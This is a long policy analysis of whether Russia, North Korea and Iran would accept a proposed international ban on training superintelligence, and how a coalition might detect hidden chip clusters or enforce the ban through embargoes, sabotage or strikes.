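All three governments say the United States can't be relied on to keep its word, and they can point to several cases. Washington left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights in 2020. In 2001 it rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the biological weapons ban. It has never ratified the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, and Russia cited this when it withdrew its own ratification in 2023.

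These cases differ. The treaties on missile defence, intermediate-range missiles (INF) and surveillance flights allowed withdrawal with notice, and the United States left the INF Treaty after complaining for years about a Russian missile that the treaty banned. Leaving openly also gives the other side time to react, unlike secret cheating. The US withdrawal from the Iran deal is the most damaging example because inspectors were reporting that Iran had complied.

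North Korea often points to Libya, which gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003. When Western air strikes on Libya began in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry called the earlier deal a trick to disarm the country before attacking it. Ukraine had a similar experience with Russia. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

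The US Senate never ratified the Iran nuclear deal, so Trump could leave it on his own authority. A state asked to surrender AI chips would therefore want more than a president's signature. Ratification would make it harder for a later president to leave, but not impossible, since George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had ratified. Foreign inspectors in American data centres might reassure a suspicious government more than ratification would.

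### How the cheating came to light

The times in this table are rough, because nobody outside these governments knows exactly when some of the work began.

| Secret activity | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 14 years after the ban took effect | A defector |
| Russian Novichok | Up to 20 years after Russia joined the ban | A poisoning abroad |
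| Russia's banned cruise missile | About 6 years from first test to public accusation | American intelligence |
| North Korean plutonium | Months after inspections began | Inspectors' samples |
| North Korean uranium enrichment | About 5 years | American intelligence |
| Iranian nuclear work | 18 years | An exiled opposition group and the inspections that followed |

Inspectors made the first discovery in only one of the six cases, when they tested North Korea's plutonium. In the other cases, they were good at verifying governments' declarations and at investigating once somebody told them where to look. This history therefore strongly supports MIRI's plan to protect and reward informants. The plan would help most in Russia, where scientists have defected or spoken out before, and least in North Korea, which few people with secrets manage to leave.

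Taking fourteen or eighteen years to discover cheating would be far too long for an AI ban, because better methods could let a few thousand chips match today's largest training runs well before then. A cluster of that size would be easier to find than a laboratory, but hidden work on algorithms needs far fewer chips. The table also omits any cheating that was never discovered.

### Russia's resistance in Geneva

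Russia has opposed new international law on AI most openly in talks about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026.

A clear majority of states wanted to negotiate a binding agreement on AI weapons by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how Russia first blocked the agenda, then joined the United States in weakening the proposal over five days. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. By the last night, the draft no longer promised a treaty, but Russia still objected to the words "negotiate"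 and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may have no legal force.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, puts more of the blame on Russia. Diplomats told the newspaper that the Russians were filibustering while the Americans were looking for a compromise. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea also preferred a nonbinding agreement. Iran and China were among the countries that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol. Iran risked little by doing so, since it isn't a party to the convention and a new protocol would not bind it unless it chose to join.

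Votes in the UN General Assembly follow a similar pattern. Russia voted against the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, which passed by 152 votes to 4 and 166 to 3. North Korea abstained in 2023 and voted against in 2024. Iran has tended to abstain. In 2025 the United States also voted against, so opposition to rules on military AI does not reliably distinguish potential holdouts from potential leaders of a ban.

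Autonomous weapons are also a poor test of what Russia would do about superintelligence. Russia uses drones with AI in Ukraine every day, so a treaty on them would restrict something it already has, while a superintelligence ban would prohibit something it probably can't build. The Geneva talks are better evidence of how Russia negotiates. Any plan that needed unanimous agreement would let Moscow spend years arguing over wording. *A Tentative Draft* notes that even the first START treaty, between two governments that both wanted it, took nine years of intermittent talks.

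### The UN forum Russia prefers

Four days after the Geneva conference, Russian newspapers reported that a UN General Assembly committee had adopted a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). North Korea co-sponsored the draft, along with Belarus, Burkina Faso and Nicaragua. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

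Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026) reports that the Russian-drafted resolution deals with the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI governance. It leaves out military uses. Kommersant quotes Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, as saying that the resolution's supporters wanted to build their digital future without dictates from a few countries and corporations.

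So Russia is willing to discuss AI rules at the UN, provided that the discussion doesn't cover its weapons and the United States doesn't run it. It was less willing in July 2023, when its representative questioned whether the Security Council should discuss AI. The November text would not limit anyone's training runs, and only 44% of the countries that took part in the vote supported it. But it indicates fairly clearly which of MIRI's two plans Russia could accept. Chumakov's remarks are consistent with a body in which every member has a vote, while a council made up of the United States and China is very close to what he was complaining about.

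Russia is also willing to regulate AI at home. The State Duma passed the country's first comprehensive AI law in July 2026. It creates a category of "trusted" models, which federal agencies check for security and which get preference in state purchasing. Gateway House's *The Kremlin* adds that AI systems must fit "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Officials who can inspect a model for those purposes could probably enforce a limit on its training, if the Kremlin wanted one.

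### What Putin has said

In 2017, Putin called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly on AI and said that Russia would share its knowledge if it came first (Fortune, 2017). He said this in the same remarks as his most quoted line on AI, that whoever led in it would rule the world, which on its own sounds like a declaration that Russia would race.

Putin returned to the subject on 26 November 2026, at Sber's annual AI conference in Moscow. He said that having the most advanced AI no longer guarantees technological superiority (Anadolu Ajansı's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*). He also warned banks about lending to projects with giant computing centres, whose commercial success was uncertain (Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026)). Russia is far behind in AI, so he has an obvious reason to say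 that first place doesn't matter. But if he believes it, he has less reason to gamble on building superintelligence.

The line that matters most for a ban came in the same speech, when Putin said of foreign suppliers that Russia must not end up in a situation where somebody presses a button and everything stops working. RIA Novosti's *Путин призвал добиваться независимости ИИ-технологий в России* (2026) also quotes him recalling that Russia's partners had "simply left" and put its companies in a difficult position. He also worried that foreigners might secretly use foreign-supplied software for their own purposes.

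Putin's objection would also apply to an international agreement, though he was not rejecting one. Under *A Tentative Draft*, the agency could order a member to pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if it saw worrying abilities. It could also demand copies of the model during training. These powers would give the agency some foreign control over Russian AI development, and Putin told the same audience that Russia must set the safety requirements for its models itself. He added that Russia should not impose excessive prohibitions or try to block technologies, because "it just cannot be done".

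Putin takes some of the risks of AI seriously. He said that AI had reached a new level of autonomy (RIA Novosti) and that it could become an even more powerful weapon in human hands (Sputnik). But he did not describe, in either remark, a system that nobody can control, which is the danger that would give Russia a reason to want a ban.

### Has anyone spoken about superintelligence?

Putin came closest to a direct answer in his speech at the same conference in November 2023. He dismissed proposals to pause work on "so-called strong artificial intelligence", which usually means AI at roughly the human level or above. He said it was "simply impossible to ban it", according to an archived news report on News Sniffer. In remarks carried by the Daily Journal, he said that if Russia banned something, it would develop elsewhere "and we will only fall behind".

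That is an argument against Russia stopping alone, and it has much less force against an agreement that also stopped the United States and China. In the same speech, Putin said he expected that countries would eventually be able to agree on security guidelines for AI. But his claim that bans are impossible does weigh against such an agreement, because a leader who thinks everyone will cheat will see little point in complying himself.

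In August 2024, Iran's Supreme Leader at the time, Ali Khamenei, told the new government that powerful countries would one day set up an agency for AI like the IAEA, and that others would then need its permission to use parts of the technology. This is close to MIRI's plan, and he disliked the idea. He wanted Iran to master the deeper layers of AI before that happened. He was speaking about access to AI in general, not superintelligence, but many Iranian officials probably share his suspicion of such an agency after two decades of nuclear inspections.

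There is even less evidence of North Korea's position on AI rules. It co-sponsored Russia's resolution and votes with Moscow on military AI, but this may reflect their alliance more than any view of its own about the technology.

The silence of Russia, North Korea and Iran on a superintelligence ban doesn't mean they would refuse one. Nobody has made any government a formal offer, and all three would have reason to keep quiet before bargaining began.

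### How far does the nuclear record carry over?

The nuclear cases probably make these governments look more likely to build superintelligence than they are. North Korea left the NPT, suffered for it, and now has weapons that make invading it extremely dangerous. Its leaders can reasonably think they chose well. If MIRI is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, building one would bring no such protection.

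The Soviet biological programme is the best counterexample. The Soviet Union prepared smallpox and plague for use as weapons, although both diseases spread from person to person and could have killed its own people. The programme was secret, so it was a poor deterrent. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating as well. Suspicion and the interests of a large secret bureaucracy were enough to keep the work going for years. A government could drift into dangerous AI research in the same way, without anyone at the top deciding to risk extinction.

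Nuclear weapons also have a recognisable threshold, which Iran approached to gain leverage. It enriched uranium to 60% without building a bomb, so it had something to bargain with and could still stop. A state might try the same with AI by training ever larger models and offering to halt in exchange for concessions, but it would have no reliable way to tell when to stop.

Nuclear programmes are also easier to watch because they need uranium or plutonium, which leave traces that inspectors can find years later. A training run leaves nothing comparable once someone wipes the disks. A hidden cluster still needs power and chips from a few manufacturers, so the coalition could watch for it much as inspectors watch for centrifuges. But a better training method is only knowledge, which makes biological weapons a closer comparison.

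The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else, and Iran has complained about that for decades. MIRI's proposed superintelligence ban would partly avoid this weakness because it would stop the United States and China from training larger models as well. Both would keep the powerful models they already have, so the complaint wouldn't disappear, but Russia, North Korea and Iran could no longer say that the United States was forbidding them something it was still building.

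## Could the members stop a state that refused?

The members could probably wreck any large AI project in Iran, though the air strikes of 2025 and 2026 show that much of a programme can survive. An attack on North Korea or Russia would risk nuclear war, and Russia would have good reason to doubt that anyone would attack it. Cutting off the supply of chips to those two countries would probably achieve more than bombing them, if China really enforced the cut-off.

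### From export controls to air strikes

Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members would refuse chips to every non-member, whatever it was doing. Harsher measures would require "credible evidence" that a state was doing banned work or about to start. Members would then normally try trade sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, Article XII would allow members to sabotage the work with cyber operations, seize the chips, and attack the hardware with military force. In an emergency, a member could skip the earlier steps.

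Chips are easiest to seize before they arrive. In October 2003 a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya docked at an Italian port at the request of the American and German governments, and officials removed the parts. Seizing a working cluster inside a hostile country would take soldiers on the ground.

Any member could decide on its own to attack. As soon as security allowed, it would have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The governing council would review the attack only afterwards, and could call for sanctions on the attacker if it judged the attack unnecessary or badly aimed. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured attack, but a holdout would not be bound by that promise and could respond as it would to any act of war.

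Article XII invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how far this lets a state strike first. The traditional test, which comes from an 1837 dispute between the United States and Britain, requires a threat so immediate that it leaves no time for deliberation, but a training run that lasts for months does leave time. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calling the attack on Iran "a clear miscalculation" that should not have happened. Members could agree that superintelligence justifies a first strike, but they would also need airspace and help with sanctions from countries that might not accept this.

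Appealing to the Security Council would be pointless against Russia, which can veto any resolution, and might be pointless against its partners. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea since 2009. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. The sanctions stayed in force, but the panel, which had been investigating reported North Korean arms shipments to Russia, stopped work a month later. The draft requires only an appeal to the Council, so a veto would not stop a member from acting. But the coalition would have to enforce sanctions by itself, and holdouts could help each other evade them.

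### Sabotage without a treaty

Some strategists think rivals would stop each other even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that sees a rival making a bid for superintelligence has reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rival might lose control of its system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to disarm other nuclear powers. Sabotage could range from covertly degrading a training run to destroying a data centre. Governments can foresee this response, which should deter them from making a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading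 powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

The ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP may be arbitrary, but it is definite, which helps answer the common objection that nobody would know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves by small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments tell each other in advance which actions would bring which response, though they count setting those thresholds among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

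Critics also doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's work. Hendrycks and colleagues propose openness about data centres, which is a reasonable answer for the United States and China. It would help little with a holdout, because a government willing to accept such openness would have less reason to stay outside the ban.

Sabotage is also a much milder punishment than nuclear retaliation, because the victim can replace the destroyed computers. But delay may be enough if the attacker can repeat the sabotage more easily than the victim can rebuild. A state under a chip embargo rebuilds very slowly, so on this point the theory fits holdouts better than the superpowers it was written for.

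The most serious objection to attacking a state's data centres is that the state may retaliate. Placing data centres far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, would reduce the deaths and perhaps the anger, but it wouldn't restrain a ruler who had already threatened to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

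Russia could make the same threat against the members. If it refused to join the ban and caught an American or Chinese laboratory cheating, it could sabotage the laboratory's work, which would help enforce the ban.

### Would anyone notice?

Scher and colleagues would look for hidden chips using sales records, satellite pictures, power monitoring, espionage and informants. How well this worked would depend mostly on the size of the hidden project. The table is based on assumed power use of 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling, and 1.2 kilowatts for an average American home.

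| Hidden H100s | Power | Same as | Would intelligence services find it? | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 12,000 homes | Probably | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 1,200 homes | Uncertain | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.14 megawatts | 120 homes | Quite difficult | 80 years |

A cluster small enough to hide is also slow. With today's methods, a state that wants to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP within a year needs a site that other governments would probably find. That protection would weaken as methods improved.

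Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A data centre releasing fourteen megawatts of heat into air or water would show up on a satellite's thermal camera if it stood alone, but much less clearly beside a steelworks or a power station. Russian data centres already have about 2,600 megawatts of grid capacity, so another fourteen would hardly stand out. In North Korea, which is mostly dark at night, a building with a large and constant power supply would be much easier to notice.

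Satellite images can show construction but usually not its purpose. Iran's nuclear programme is one of the most closely watched in the world, but the IAEA doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still couldn't say seventeen months later whether the plant held any nuclear material. Remote images also show building work at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex near Natanz. *IAEA says nuclear watchdog has observed construction at Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Berman, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has no "concrete information" about what goes on inside. An underground data centre would be just as hard to identify from above.

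Purchases are a better clue, because a cluster needs transformers, cooling systems and fast network equipment as well as chips. Hendrycks and colleagues also want new AI chips to report their location, which would expose any that are smuggled but wouldn't cover the millions of chips already sold. A state could split its chips among many small sites and train across the internet, but this is slower and harder, and the draft treaty restricts research that would make it easier.

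Informants have exposed more secret weapons work than inspectors have, but a project with a thousand chips might need only a few dozen people, and a police state can watch that many people and their families closely. The draft also gives inspectors no right to enter a non-member's territory. It only encourages members to spy on non-members, so the few governments with good satellites and large intelligence services would do most of the spying.

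Intelligence services can also detect threats that don't exist. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over chemical and biological weapons that it no longer had. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, which made it look guilty. A holdout that refused inspections merely to protect military secrets would look guilty too, and the draft allows an attack based on "credible evidence" rather than proof.

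### What did bombing Iran achieve?

The first campaign, in June 2025, lasted twelve days. Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except the new one at Isfahan, whose condition is unknown. President Trump said they had obliterated the main nuclear sites.

The second campaign began on 28 February 2026 and was far larger. Israel dropped more than 18,000 bombs. After the first five weeks, the American military said it had hit nearly 80% of Iran's nuclear industrial base and attacked about 90% of its weapons factories, according to The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly rebuilding sites* (2026).

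The uranium appears to have survived both. In February the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for nine or ten bombs after a few weeks of further processing. Jakes (2026), in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands*, reports that most of it lies near Isfahan, and that officials and experts thought the war might have slowed the programme but had not stopped it. However, the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai told Cohen (2026), in *The threat from Isfahan*, that the strikes had caused a significant delay, though Iran still had the means to rebuild.

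Iran's rebuilding has been uneven. Satellite images showed it digging out the tunnels of one missile base within months and repaving the road to another within weeks. At the nuclear sites, images from July showed repairs at Pickaxe Mountain and the Parchin military complex but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*. In September the United States was developing a new bomb for Pickaxe Mountain (The Jerusalem Post's *Grossi*), which suggests its existing bombs might not reach deep enough.

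An AI project would be easier to cripple than a store of uranium. Uranium can sit in a sealed tunnel for years, but a cluster needs constant power and cooling, so an attacker who can't reach the chips can still hit the electrical transformers and air shafts. Iran could dig out a tunnel much more easily than it could replace a thousand H100s under an embargo. The model is harder to destroy than the cluster, because engineers routinely save copies during training, and a copy fits on a few disks that someone can carry to another site.

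The strikes also made Iran harder to monitor. It has not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in June 2025. A coalition that bombed a data centre might destroy the chips it knew about and lose track of the rest.

The fighting also escalated. The opening strikes of the second campaign killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials. Iran retaliated, and one of its drones killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. American investigators called the bombardment of US bases that day the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. In June, after another round of American strikes, Iran fired at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan (AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran* (2026)).

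The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June that was supposed to end the war, but talks have stalled. They still exchange strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, and the United States is blockading Iran's ports, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). On 1 December Trump said he no longer needed an agreement. Iranian officials said the same day that if Iran could not export oil, nobody in the region would.

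So the coalition could almost certainly destroy any large Iranian cluster it found, and Iran could not easily replace it. It is much less clear that force could make Iran give up for good, or that members would accept consequences like these every few years for as long as the ban lasted.

### North Korea

Heavy sanctions punished North Korea for its nuclear programme but did not stop it. MIRI presents the case as a good example of how the world can treat a country that defies its rules, but it is a better example of what happens when sanctions fail and nobody dares to go further.

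The United States came close to attacking North Korea in 1994, when the Clinton administration prepared a plan to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon. It negotiated instead, partly because North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul in reply. North Korea now has nuclear weapons too, and a law it passed in 2022 calls for an immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. Kim Jong Un could easily mistake a raid on a computing centre for the start of an attempt to kill him, especially after what happened to Khamenei.

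The target would hardly justify that risk, because a cluster of a thousand H100s would need years for a single frontier-scale training run. An American president would have time to try other options, and South Korea and Japan would insist on it.

Cyber sabotage is less dangerous, but North Korea is an unusually difficult target. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. American officials later told journalists that a similar attempt on North Korea had failed because the attackers couldn't get into its isolated networks. A cluster with no connection to the outside world would have the same protection. Saboteurs might do better by tampering with chips before smugglers delivered them.

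The remaining option is to stop chips at the border. Most of North Korea's imports come from China, and much of the rest from Russia. If both countries searched cargo thoroughly, North Korea would struggle to acquire even a thousand matching chips, however much cryptocurrency it had stolen. If only China did, the chips could still come through Russia.

### Would Russia believe a threat?

Ukraine showed in October 2026 how fragile Russian data centres are. Its drones hit three of Yandex's six centres between 8 and 11 October, though the company had practised for losing only one. They then hit Sber's AI hub in Balakovo on 14 October and a data centre serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) explains that a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to such a building, and that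 Russia doesn't have enough air defences to cover so large a country.

All three of Yandex's supercomputers went out of service, including Chervonenkis, Russia's most powerful publicly disclosed machine. Smoke may have done more harm than fire, because the centres cool their servers with outside air and soot conducts electricity, so it can short out the circuit boards it settles on. In Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), specialists thought that cleaning could take months and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years, though Yandex has disclosed little about the damage.

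Russia was more exposed than Ukraine because its laws and Western sanctions keep its important computing in the country. Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, as DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026) points out. But the attacks did not stop Russian AI development. Sber launched GigaChat 4 six weeks after the drones hit Balakovo, so it had either finished training the model before the strike or trained it elsewhere.

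Russia plans to make its data centres harder to hit. In late October the digital ministry recommended putting strategically important centres underground or in bunkers (The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026)). The telecoms company Rostelecom is discussing an underground centre with the mining company Nornickel. Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026) reports that a Rostelecom source described going underground as the last of three protections, after keeping backup copies and spreading the computers over several sites. Putin has also ordered plans for new data centres in two coal regions, Kemerovo and Yakutia. Trapnell's *Russia Maps Out New Data Center Plans* (2026) reports that the governor of Kemerovo has suggested using old mines, which would provide shelter and natural cooling.

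These are still plans, and fitting out a mine with servers takes years. Rostelecom's design would stop drones and some missiles, but probably not the heaviest American bombs. Kemerovo is about 3,000 kilometres from Ukraine, beyond the range of most drones but not of American missiles. Even so, each of these measures would make a quick, limited strike less likely to succeed. A coalition might have to hit several sites deep inside Russia at once, and Russian radar operators might not be able to tell such an attack from the start of a nuclear war.

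Ukraine has hit Russian data centres without provoking a nuclear response. Russia's doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the country's sovereignty or territory, and losing some computers falls well short of that. But Ukraine had much less to lose than the United States or China would, because it was already at war and Russia was already bombing its cities.

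A rough calculation shows what a leader would have to believe. Let p be the chance that a Russian project, left alone, ends in catastrophe, k the chance that an attack prevents this, and w the chance that the attack starts a nuclear war. If the leader considers the two disasters equally bad, attacking makes sense only when

k × p > w.

For a project many years from success, p might be 2%. If k is one half, the attack is worthwhile only when the risk of nuclear war is below 1%, and few advisers would promise a risk that low. Once the project is close to success and p is 50%, the leader could accept a risk of up to 25%. A leader who thought extinction ten times worse than nuclear war could accept a 10% risk even at the early stage. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Moscow could doubt a threat for years. The threat would become believable only near the end of the project, when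 Russia had already spread out its chips and copied its results.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that enforcement could mean war and argues that saving humanity would justify it. Leaders who were sure of the danger might well agree, and if they said so plainly, Putin might believe them. But if Russia were the holdout, the threat would have to deter a government that can destroy every country making it.

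The members would have safer options than bombing. They could recruit Sber's engineers, corrupt its training data or intercept its chips. Russia has skilled hackers and could do the same to them. Each act of sabotage might delay the project by months without giving either side a reason to start a war.

### Could Chinese pressure replace force?

China could hurt a Russian project by not selling to it. China supplies most of the AI chips that Russia can still import, and the October attacks increased Russia's need for replacements. Withholding sales would not involve missiles, so Moscow would have little excuse for a military response.

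Recent experience suggests this pressure would only partly work. After the United States threatened foreign banks with sanctions in December 2023, Chinese banks delayed or refused many Russian payments, and Chinese exports to Russia fell for several months. Traders then found smaller banks and middlemen, and much of the business recovered. But the banks had acted to avoid American sanctions, without any request from Beijing. A Chinese government that believed its own survival was at stake would try much harder to stop the trade.

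China has even more power over North Korea, since it accounts for well over 90% of the country's recorded trade and supplies much of its oil. In 2003 China reportedly shut an oil pipeline for three days to push North Korea into talks, which began soon afterwards. It also voted for tough UN sanctions in 2016 and 2017, but North Korea kept testing bombs and missiles. China has never pressed hard enough to risk the regime's collapse, which could bring refugees and then American troops to its border. Giving up a few thousand chips would be much easier for Kim than giving up his nuclear weapons, so less pressure might be enough. Russia could undermine that pressure by supplying the oil itself.

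Before the war, China bought most of Iran's exported oil, but the American blockade now restricts that trade whatever China wants. So China might influence Iran more by offering to buy again as part of a settlement than by threatening to stop.

Chinese leaders would also hesitate to weaken Russia, their most powerful partner against the United States, while they still expected a conflict over Taiwan. They would probably ask Washington for concessions in return for their help, perhaps on the chip controls that hold back Chinese companies. Even a strict embargo would leave Russia with its existing chips, models and engineers, so members would still have to watch for better training methods developed there.
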